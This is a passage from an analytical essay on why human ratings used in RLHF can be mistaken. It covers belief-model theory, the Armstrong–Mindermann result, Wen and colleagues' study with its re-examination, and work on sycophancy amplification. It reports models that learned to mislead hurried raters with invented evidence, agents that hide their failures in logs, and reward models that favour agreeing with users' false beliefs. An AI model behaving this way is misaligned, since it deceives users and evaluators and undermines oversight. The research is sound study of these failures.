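Their simplest example is a child who rates stories. Suppose children care about only four things in a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. One story has one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lessons, and the child rates it 1. Another has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons, and she rates it 4. The only values that fit both ratings are 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Her ratings of two more stories, one combining moral lessons with rule-breaking and the other combining them with scariness, show that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness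 at 1. From these four ratings, we can predict what she will think of any story, as long as the list of features is right and their values simply add up.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the return. A model is complete whenever the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes she sees in the things she rates. Roughly, she has to notice each kind of feature at least some of the time.

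Suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. She never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, so her ratings give no information about how much she minds them, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her ratings perfectly. If she also rates a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability she does notice, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the other one. A Humean would expect this, since she disliked vulnerabilities all along, but her dislike could affect a rating only when she believed she had found one. Her mistaken rating doesn't harm the inference, provided the developer knows it was mistaken.

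A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré say that one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the other can. If a model that covers the evaluator's is also complete, any desires within it that fit the ratings give the correct return for every run, so the developer doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact features.

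In their example, a hand can press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator watches from below. She doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected. The developer's model tracks every exact position but assumes this indifference. It covers her way of thinking and leaves no ambiguity about her desires. Without that assumption, her ratings would also fit a desire for the hand to press in one position and an equally strong aversion to its pressing in the mirror-image position, because the two look identical from below.

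For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the list of features, since earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in them. The developer would also need a version of the model that misses whatever the evaluator misses. To get one, the developer might show the model only what the evaluator saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in training.

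Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and it does look like the weakest. A model can imitate a person's answers without sharing the person's blind spots internally, and they cite research in which a model's internal state indicated the truth while its output was false. Their main theory also assumes that evaluators give numerical scores. If evaluators make comparisons instead, the guarantee can fail for the kind of representations that large models have. They ran no experiments, so it remains untested whether any such model would cover a real evaluator's beliefs and whether training on the result would beat ordinary RLHF.

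### When the beliefs are unknown too

All these methods need the evaluator's beliefs as an input. Without them, different desires can fit the same ratings. The trusting evaluator in the last section valued every silent log at 1 because she was sure that the agent had stopped. Another evaluator might know that the agent failed and hid the error, and value that outcome at 1 because she likes to be spared bad news. If both value a logged failure at −4, they will give the same ratings, although only the trusting one is mistaken.

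One response is to infer beliefs and desires together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that does this for simulated people choosing where to eat. In one example, a person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. They may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or they may have avoided the shorter route because it passes a doughnut shop and they know they would give in. The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and calculates how likely the route would be under each. The route is good evidence that the person likes noodles if they thought the noodle shop was open, but no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

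Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. Forty people wrote their own explanations of the roundabout route, and the program agreed with them about which three kinds of explanation were the most plausible. Another 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A method that treats every lapse as random noise infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The program instead gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so too. The judges were nearly evenly split, and agreement with them shows that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but both could be wrong. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement for later work.

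The program can reach a conclusion because its model includes only a few kinds of people. They all try to get a lunch they like, and fail only because of false beliefs, a weakness for immediate rewards or random slips.

### Any desire fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without such restrictions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Suppose an observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the evidence if $p(R) = \pi$.

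By their first theorem, every reward function fits the person's behaviour $\pi$ when paired with some planner. One proves this by choosing the planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward. Watching the person for longer can't help, since the observer already knows all their behaviour. Whatever an AI system then does for this person, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the evidence.

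Scientists face the same problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and by this measure some of the simplest pairs are absurd. For example, the person might want nothing and behave as they do anyway, or they might want, at each moment, to do exactly what they then do. Neither pair needs a much longer program than the behaviour itself.

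Every sensible pair also has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so a person with the opposite desires and the opposite planner behaves the same way. Reversing the two signs adds hardly anything to the length of the program. In the robot hand experiment, the mirror image is an evaluator who hates grasps but always chooses what she hates, so she picks the clip that looks most like a grasp.

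The proof depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gives the sensible pair a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how each bias works. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full description would have to include this. Even if this argument is wrong, the mirror image would still be about as simple as the original.

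Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is, with the reward function as the "ought" and behaviour as the "is". This seems slightly off, because on Hume's own view what a person wants is an ordinary fact about that person, like being thirsty. The gap they found is between two kinds of fact, how people behave and what they want. It resembles Hume's gap in that we need a further premise to cross it. They call such premises normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

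An example in their appendix is closer to the problem of ratings. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which only one hand could beat. Bob has been betting as though he has that hand. Alice calls, so they will compare cards. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that he probably has something weaker. Or she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will win. Her desires and beliefs in the two cases are opposite, but she calls in both.

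Armstrong and Mindermann write a short algorithm for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the algorithm would know which Alice they were dealing with, even though they couldn't tell from the call. But this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance, and a human brain has no such labels.

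### What would settle the matter for Karl

Philosophers were working on this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and the meanings of his words, if we knew everything about him as a physical system. Lewis's evidence includes not only Karl's behavior but also the state of every particle in his body, his entire history, and which things in him cause which others.

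Two of Lewis's principles bear on ratings. His rationalisation principle is that we should give Karl beliefs and desires that make his behaviour rational. This rules out the evaluator who hates grasps and keeps choosing them, but not a Karl who wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he does, since he would be perfectly rational. The principle of charity rules out that Karl. It requires us to give Karl the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place, and we would not have wanted only to move our arms exactly as he moves his.

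These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and good ones, but charity can mislead anyone who interprets ratings. The evaluator who likes to be spared bad news has an unusual desire. A charitable developer, who would hate to have failures hidden, will assume she is a trusting person with a false belief, "correct" her ratings, and train an agent she doesn't want. Charity works best for people who resemble the interpreter, and raters often differ from developers in country and line of work.

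In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) came to think that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". His original question would have been right if Karl, the person being interpreted, were a unique being, but Karl belongs to a kind. This is encouraging for developers, who have many raters. If nearly all raters who approve of silent logs are dismayed when they learn about the hidden failures, that is some evidence that a rater who hasn't been told would be dismayed too. It is weaker evidence about a rater who is unusual in other ways.

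### A hidden desire, or no fact about it

In Lang and colleagues' model, there is always a fact about what the evaluator wants, even when we can't tell what it is, because the model starts from a definite $G$. If her ratings don't show whether a success with errors suppressed is worth 11 or 21 to her, that only limits what the developer can learn.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. It shows that there is no fact about what people want only if we add the assumption that wanting something is nothing more than behaving in a certain way. Some defenders of revealed preference might accept that assumption. But the two versions of Alice make the same call for different reasons, and the difference between them is a fact about what happens inside her. Lewis counts such facts as evidence, so the theorem doesn't show that his problem has no solution.

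Other philosophers have argued that even complete evidence would leave several interpretations equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea from W. V. Quine through Donald Davidson to Lewis and Daniel Dennett. It describes the thesis as holding that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. A realist can reply that if two interpretations satisfy every principle we have, we may not have found all the principles yet.

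If evaluators have definite desires that their ratings don't reveal, this doesn't refute the Humean view, which defines what makes a rating mistaken without implying that anyone can find out. It is a problem for developers who hope to separate mistaken ratings from sincere ones by analysing the ratings alone. It is equally a problem for those who want to train on informed desires, since they too have to start from what the person wants now. Someone who treats approval as the final standard can ignore the problem, at least if they only want approval of a log.

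Developers can learn more about what an evaluator wants by showing her what really happened and asking her again. The trusting evaluator will change her rating of the silent log, while the one who likes to be spared bad news will object to being told. The new rating is still only behaviour, and the mirror-image person would have given it too. But to rule out the mirror image, one need only assume that people mostly choose what they want, and the standard choice rule of RLHF already assumes this. The practical limits are more serious. Someone has to know what really happened, and telling an evaluator may change what she wants, rather than merely help her see how to get what she wanted before.

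If there were no fact about which beliefs and desires an evaluator has, the Humean would have a much more serious problem. There would be no fact about whether her approval of the silent log was a mistake, because that depends on whether she is trusting or dislikes bad news. Theories of informed desire would have mostly the same problem. There may still be a fact about whether she would change her rating after seeing the whole run, but the change would not show whether she had corrected a false belief or changed her mind about what matters. Objectivists could still say that an agent which hides its failures is a bad one. A standard based on the evaluator's role would also still apply, since an inspector who passes a failed installation has done the job badly whatever she wanted.

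There is very likely some fact about what evaluators want. The people who judged the robot hand wanted to pick out real grasps, or at least to follow the instructions, and the idea that they may equally well have hated grasps is worth taking seriously only in a proof. But there may be no fact about some of the details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. An evaluator who has never thought about successful installations with errors suppressed may have no settled view of how much worse they are than plain ones, if they are worse at all. If a developer explains the difference and asks her to put a number on it, she will probably give one, but she may be making up her mind as she answers.

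## Raters who approve outputs they cannot check

The last two sections used simulated evaluators, with beliefs assigned by the theory. Wen and colleagues tested real people in 2024, and other researchers soon cited their study as evidence that training on human approval teaches models to mislead raters. A later re-examination found serious faults in how the team trained the models, so the study supports a narrower conclusion.

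### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues compared two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it, and the other wrote programs to solve puzzles. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Nobody told the raters whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

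At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, the raters could read about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes, so they could check an argument against only parts of the text.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a task-specific reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained to predict the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 official tests per problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the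 correlation of 0.63 between raters.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that raters approved | All verdicts that were wrong | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

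Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. In the first case, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people could not have produced this result. The raters also kept trying. The freelancers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

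Before RLHF, raters could often spot a bad argument because it defended one answer and then switched to the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. The programs also became harder to read, so the students rating them relied more on their own tests. One student wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all, and marked it correct with 100% confidence, though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

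The researchers also trained both models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect training signals. This suggests that those signals caused the misleading outputs.

### What the models were missing

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work, but while reproducing the question-answering runs they noticed that their trained models picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. The earlier estimate that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained came from GPT-4o, which compared the shortened passages with the full ones. GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its estimate is probably a fair guide. The reward models were given only the question, the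 two answers and the argument, so they had no way to distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the three set-ups, the one with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and changed the reward model's prompt to make it discount quotations that didn't match the passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

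They also tested the new set-up with the missing text removed again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed to its disappearance, and they could not afford the runs needed to tell which. They reply that the original result is fragile either way, which seems right.

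They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often hurried raters would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programs. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

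Wen and colleagues replied in a fuller version of the re-examination. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this even if the leading laboratories can. They called the study a "model organism", meaning a small example of a problem that researchers create to study it. They had not prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone, so they still described the deception as unintended.

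The first point is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, because a rater with three minutes can't read much of it either. But it doesn't explain why the policy should have to answer questions about text it never received. The original paper also presented its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline", a phrase that doesn't usually describe a model organism. A reader could not have discovered the problem from the appendix table that omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, because the table also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it.

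The finding about people still holds. Raters who were trying hard approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models that had learned to sound right. They also approved more than 40% of wrong answers from the models before RLHF, a rate that no fault in the RLHF runs can explain. But the study no longer gives much reason to think that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) called it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a flawed reward does to a model, citing a 9.4-point rise in approval alongside a 1.8-point fall in correctness. The figures are accurate, but they came from a model that mostly lacked access to the material it was answering questions about.

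Other experiments support the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). More recently, Li and colleagues reported that AI agents rewarded for results a rater could see often learned to deceive through actions the rater could not see, much as the theory of deceptive inflation predicts.

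### Twenty minutes of research

If three minutes is too short, one might give raters more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Confirmation bias*, although they were studying how well people can check an AI system that knows more than they do. They told participants that the system was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the two-choice questions correctly. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could answer from what they already knew.

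In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them also read the model's best arguments for both answers. They were no more accurate overall than the others, but they did better on questions the model had got wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The people without the list got 74% right and those with it got 73%. Neither group was more accurate than if it had always agreed with GPT-4.

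Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, on average, even when it was wrong. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 a question whatever they answered. The other 39 earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, and even so they became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Among people without the list, accuracy was 74% in both payment groups.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants expected GPT-4 to be right, and may have become more confident whenever they found support for anything it said, including true details in an argument for a false conclusion. Someone who weighed evidence well would, on average, become less confident in a false answer after researching it. But the material online may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case an unbiased participant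 might have been fooled too.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, though two did very badly. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answer first did any harm, especially since the researchers did not assign them at random.

### Checking, trusting and guessing

The program passed all four of the student's tests, so the student believed it worked. The student wanted to give the right verdict and would have changed it after seeing the official results. The approval was therefore a factual error by this report's earlier working test. Freelancers in the second study made the same kind of error when they approved wrong answers they had become sure of after twenty minutes of research. Asking such raters to be more careful is unlikely to help, because they think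 they have been careful.

Many of the raters with three minutes must have known they had not read the whole passage. A rater who thought an argument had a 60% chance of being right, and approved it, was betting sensibly. If the answer was wrong, the rater was unlucky, like the evaluator who had to choose between two proofs. But after the language model was trained with either reward model, raters approved more wrong arguments with 100% confidence, and those verdicts, taken at face value, express false beliefs.

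Wen and colleagues paid raters on this task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, so even a rater with no interest in open-access journals had a reason to judge correctly. A false belief that led to a wrong approval cost the rater $1.50 they wanted. On the Humean view, this makes the approval a mistake by the rater's own standards, whether or not anyone ought to care about journals.

Under the payment scheme for judging programs, a student who only wanted money should have claimed certainty every time. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and saying "unsure" earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked, guessing with even odds, would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by saying "unsure". The researchers say they meant to discourage "unsure",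 and warn readers not to treat the confidence scores as true probabilities.

A student who saw this and marked a 50/50 guess as certain would have made no error on Hume's view, since they would have believed nothing false and served their own ends well. But the rating would mislead anyone who took it at face value. In practice, when the students approved wrong programs after RLHF, they mostly reported 75% confidence rather than 100%, so many of them were probably trying to be honest. If any of them cared only about the money, reporting honestly was an instrumental error.

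A rater who earns a flat fee per item has even less reason to check. Suppose she only wants to finish by lunchtime, so she approves every answer that looks tidy, knowing she hasn't checked any of them. When she approves a wrong answer, she makes no error relative to her own desires. But the developer who trains on her approvals, thinking that someone checked the answers, makes an instrumental error.

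A rater who approves outputs she cannot check may still be wrong about what her ratings will lead to. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people to judge answers, gave them ten practice items, and dropped ten people who were often wrong, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Anyone who wanted to keep the job and thought blind agreement was a safe way to do so made an instrumental error. The screening also means that the false approvals in the study came mostly from people who were really trying, and ordinary rating work may include more people who aren't.

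Some ratings may not express any desire or belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. In two sets of ratings used for RLHF, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers had not cancelled out. Some of those raters may have changed their minds rather than lacked a view. On the Humean view, a rating with no desire or belief behind it can't be mistaken, but it can still do harm if a developer treats it as a preference.

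The other standards judge these approvals differently. The view that approval is final barely applies here, because the raters were asked whether an answer was correct, and liking an answer doesn't make it correct. As with the silent logs, the informed-desire standard counts even sensible bets as defective when they turn out wrong, and a good inspector would admit to being unable to check. The raters could choose "unsure", but those who judged programs earned less when they did.

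### Whose desires count

The rater who wanted to finish by lunchtime got what she wanted, but frustrated the developer's desires. Whether her approval was a mistake depends on whose desires we judge it by. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely say what they want raters' judgements for, and describes three possible purposes.

On the extension model, raters may stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge every output. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose creators wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tested how often applicants agreed with them, and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. On this model, a rating is wrong if the developers would have rated the output differently, regardless of what the rater likes. A rater who wants to do the job well can still be mistaken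 about what the developers would say.

Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model may be taken in by the same arguments as their raters. Both groups would then approve the same wrong answers, and both would be mistaken, because the developers wanted correct answers.

Raters may instead serve as evidence about something else, such as whether a program works or what most people find offensive. Then the reliability of their verdicts matters, and their desires matter only because a rater who doesn't care about the answer is less likely to look for it. The bonus for correct verdicts gave the raters a reason to want what the researchers wanted.

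Raters may also have a right to decide because they represent the public, much as a jury does. Their own desires then count directly, and a developer who disagrees has no right to overrule them. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group and probably the developer's consent. But a group with authority can still be misinformed. If a representative panel chose a medical assistant's policy because of invented statistics, its members would presumably want to vote again once they found out.

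It is not always obvious which model a company is using. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they "let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". Coyne classes this as evidence, though it sounds almost as much like authority, since the raters decide for themselves what "harmless" means. The raters may not know which model applies either. The InstructGPT instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harmless to use. Some raters may have used their own, while others may have guessed at the company's or the public's.

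Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate questions and choosing a model for each. For an answer that is charming but wrong, a developer could ask one person whether it is correct and a panel whether they like its tone. This would also help a Humean, because a rater might prefer the charming answer out of a false belief that it is correct or out of a liking for charm, and separate questions would distinguish the two.

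Whether a rater has made a mistake depends on her own desires, so the rater who wanted to finish by lunchtime made none. A developer should still discard her ratings, because whether a rating is worth training on depends on what the developer wants it for. These experiments also left out users, who have desires of their own. The people who judged the answer about open-access journals had not asked the question and were not going to act on the answer, whereas a real user would have done both and would lose more than $1.50 if the answer were wrong.

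### When a rater's mood changes

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful rating work may also change a rater's desires during a shift. Someone who has spent hours reading about violence or self-harm might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences may all change in the same direction.

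Suppose that raters are under strain when they make a fraction $f$ of the ratings, and that strain raises the probability of preferring the more comforting reply by $\delta$. If $p_0$ is the probability without strain, the overall probability is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of ratings come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply from 50% to 65%, the overall probability is 53%. Under the usual choice rule, the reward model then learns to score the comforting reply about 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove this error, because strain always shifts the ratings in the same direction.

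Training can make a small difference like this much larger. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the model they started with, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small advantage in reward changes the policy. If the penalty's strength is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3.

Nobody has shown that this happens. The numbers for strain are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from preference raters. They rely on reports about content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same kinds of contractors and see disturbing material every day. They propose looking for preferences that drift over a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Companies could do this with records that outsiders rarely see.

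If it does happen, the Humean view doesn't automatically count it as error. Suppose a rater who has read about suicide all afternoon wants more warmth from a reply than she did at nine o'clock, and reads both replies correctly. Her rating has changed because her desire has changed, not because of a false belief. She is like the tired rater in the earlier section, except that he clicked on an answer he didn't want. The developer may have good reason to prefer her morning ratings, perhaps because most users haven't spent the day reading about suicide. But that reason concerns whose desires to serve, and doesn't show that she was mistaken in the afternoon. Her afternoon ratings might be the better guide for replying to a user in distress.

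Moods can also cause false beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research suggesting that people use their feelings as information about what they are judging. A rater who is irritable after a bad shift may find a neutral reply irritating and conclude that it is rude. Her rating then rests on a false belief about the reply. It is a factual error if she would have changed it on realising that her irritation came from the shift.

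A developer could tell these cases apart by asking raters what they think a reply says, as well as which reply they prefer. If a rater calls a reply rude in the afternoon and polite the next morning, her mood has probably affected what she believes about it. If she describes it the same way both times but likes it less in the afternoon, she more likely wants something different.

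## Models that agree with users' false beliefs

People often reveal what they believe when they ask a question. Someone who asks a chatbot why Sydney became the capital of Australia doesn't know that the capital is Canberra. The model can correct them, or it can go along with the mistake and make up a history. If the user then rates the answer, the same false belief affects the rating. Unless the correction persuades them, the made-up history will seem more accurate to them than the correction.

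Like the user who felt like a prophet, this person can read the whole answer, so a better view of it would not help. But the prompt often states the false belief outright, which gives the developer a clue that was missing in the case of the silent log.

Such mistakes can teach a reward model to favour agreement with the user even when they are evenly split between opposite claims. If half of all users think a tax went up and half think it went down, a reward model given only the answers would learn to favour neither claim. But a reward model is also given the prompt, so it can learn that answers agreeing with the prompt score highly, which fits both halves of the data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that a reward model can learn this rule even from data that covers both sides of an issue. Sharma and colleagues had already found in 2023 that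 people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward model will make a policy more sycophantic. They write $A = 1$ if an answer endorses the belief the prompt conveys and $A = 0$ if it doesn't. A policy's sycophancy is how often its answers endorse the belief when the belief is false.

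Training pushes a base policy towards answers with a high reward $r$. The pressure $\beta$ is the inverse of the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then divides by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy, so that the probabilities still add up to one. The new rate of agreement is therefore the base policy's average of $A e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives their first theorem:

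$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if the base policy's answers that agree with the user have a larger $e^{\beta r}$ on average than its answers that correct the user. If the base policy agrees with probability $p$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers, the change equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$.

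Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 40%, and $\beta = 2$ raises it to 65%. If the base policy agreed only 1% of the time, as it might when it assigns high probability to the correct answer, $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement to 2.7%.

Under weak pressure, only average rewards matter, because $e^{\beta r}$ is then close to $1 + \beta r$. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

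Strong training pressure can increase agreement with false beliefs even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 5. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.5. Starting from 20% agreement, training with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the rate slightly, to 19%, but $\beta = 1$ raises it to 59% because it gives much more weight to the charming answers. A developer who saw sycophancy fall after a little training could not safely conclude that more training would reduce it further.

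Much the same happens without training if a developer has the model write $N$ answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ acts like a larger $\beta$.

### Where the reward gap comes from

A reward model learns the gap between its rewards for agreeing and correcting answers from people's comparisons. To measure the comparisons' contribution, Shapira and colleagues compute $B$, the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, across all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt. If raters follow the standard choice rule, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when $B$ is positive. If they follow it only roughly, a large enough $B$ still guarantees a positive gap.

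Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a negative $B$, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, and the reward model learns to score corrections higher on average.

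Shapira and colleagues describe $B$ as a bias in raters' preferences and suggest two sources for it. A rater may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct, or may know that the user is wrong but prefer the answer that seems more supportive. On the Humean view, only the first rater makes a factual error, provided they wanted a correct answer. But the comparisons that go into $B$ look the same in both cases.

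If shared misconceptions matter much, the problem should be worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models would be less sycophantic if different people did the two jobs, which would partly answer the question about raters that Lambert attributes to Schulman. They did not test this, and separating the jobs would not address raters who knowingly choose support over accuracy.

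Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the one that ordinary training would produce, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example, where agreement always scores one point higher, the penalty is exactly one point and the rate stays at 20%. In the example with the charming answers, the penalty at $\beta = 1$ is about 1.76 points, even though agreeing answers score lower on average.

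This penalty is neat but hard to apply, because the developer must know which prompts convey a false belief and have a reliable way to detect agreement. People often express opinions indirectly, and a policy under optimization pressure will learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The constraint also only stops training from increasing this agreement, so a base policy that agrees with users' false beliefs a fifth of the time may keep doing so. The penalty is a theoretical result, and testing it was left to future work.

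### Reward models that prefer the user's mistake

They did test the first half of the argument. They took factual questions and added a mistaken user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

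The reward models scored the truth above the user's mistake on most prompts, but a reward model that does the reverse on a third of such questions is still unreliable.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and picked the highest-scoring of $N$ answers from a model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This result nearly follows from the algebra, but it still partly tested the theory because the researchers had measured the gap on a different model's answers. They also found that, across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

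### The update that users liked

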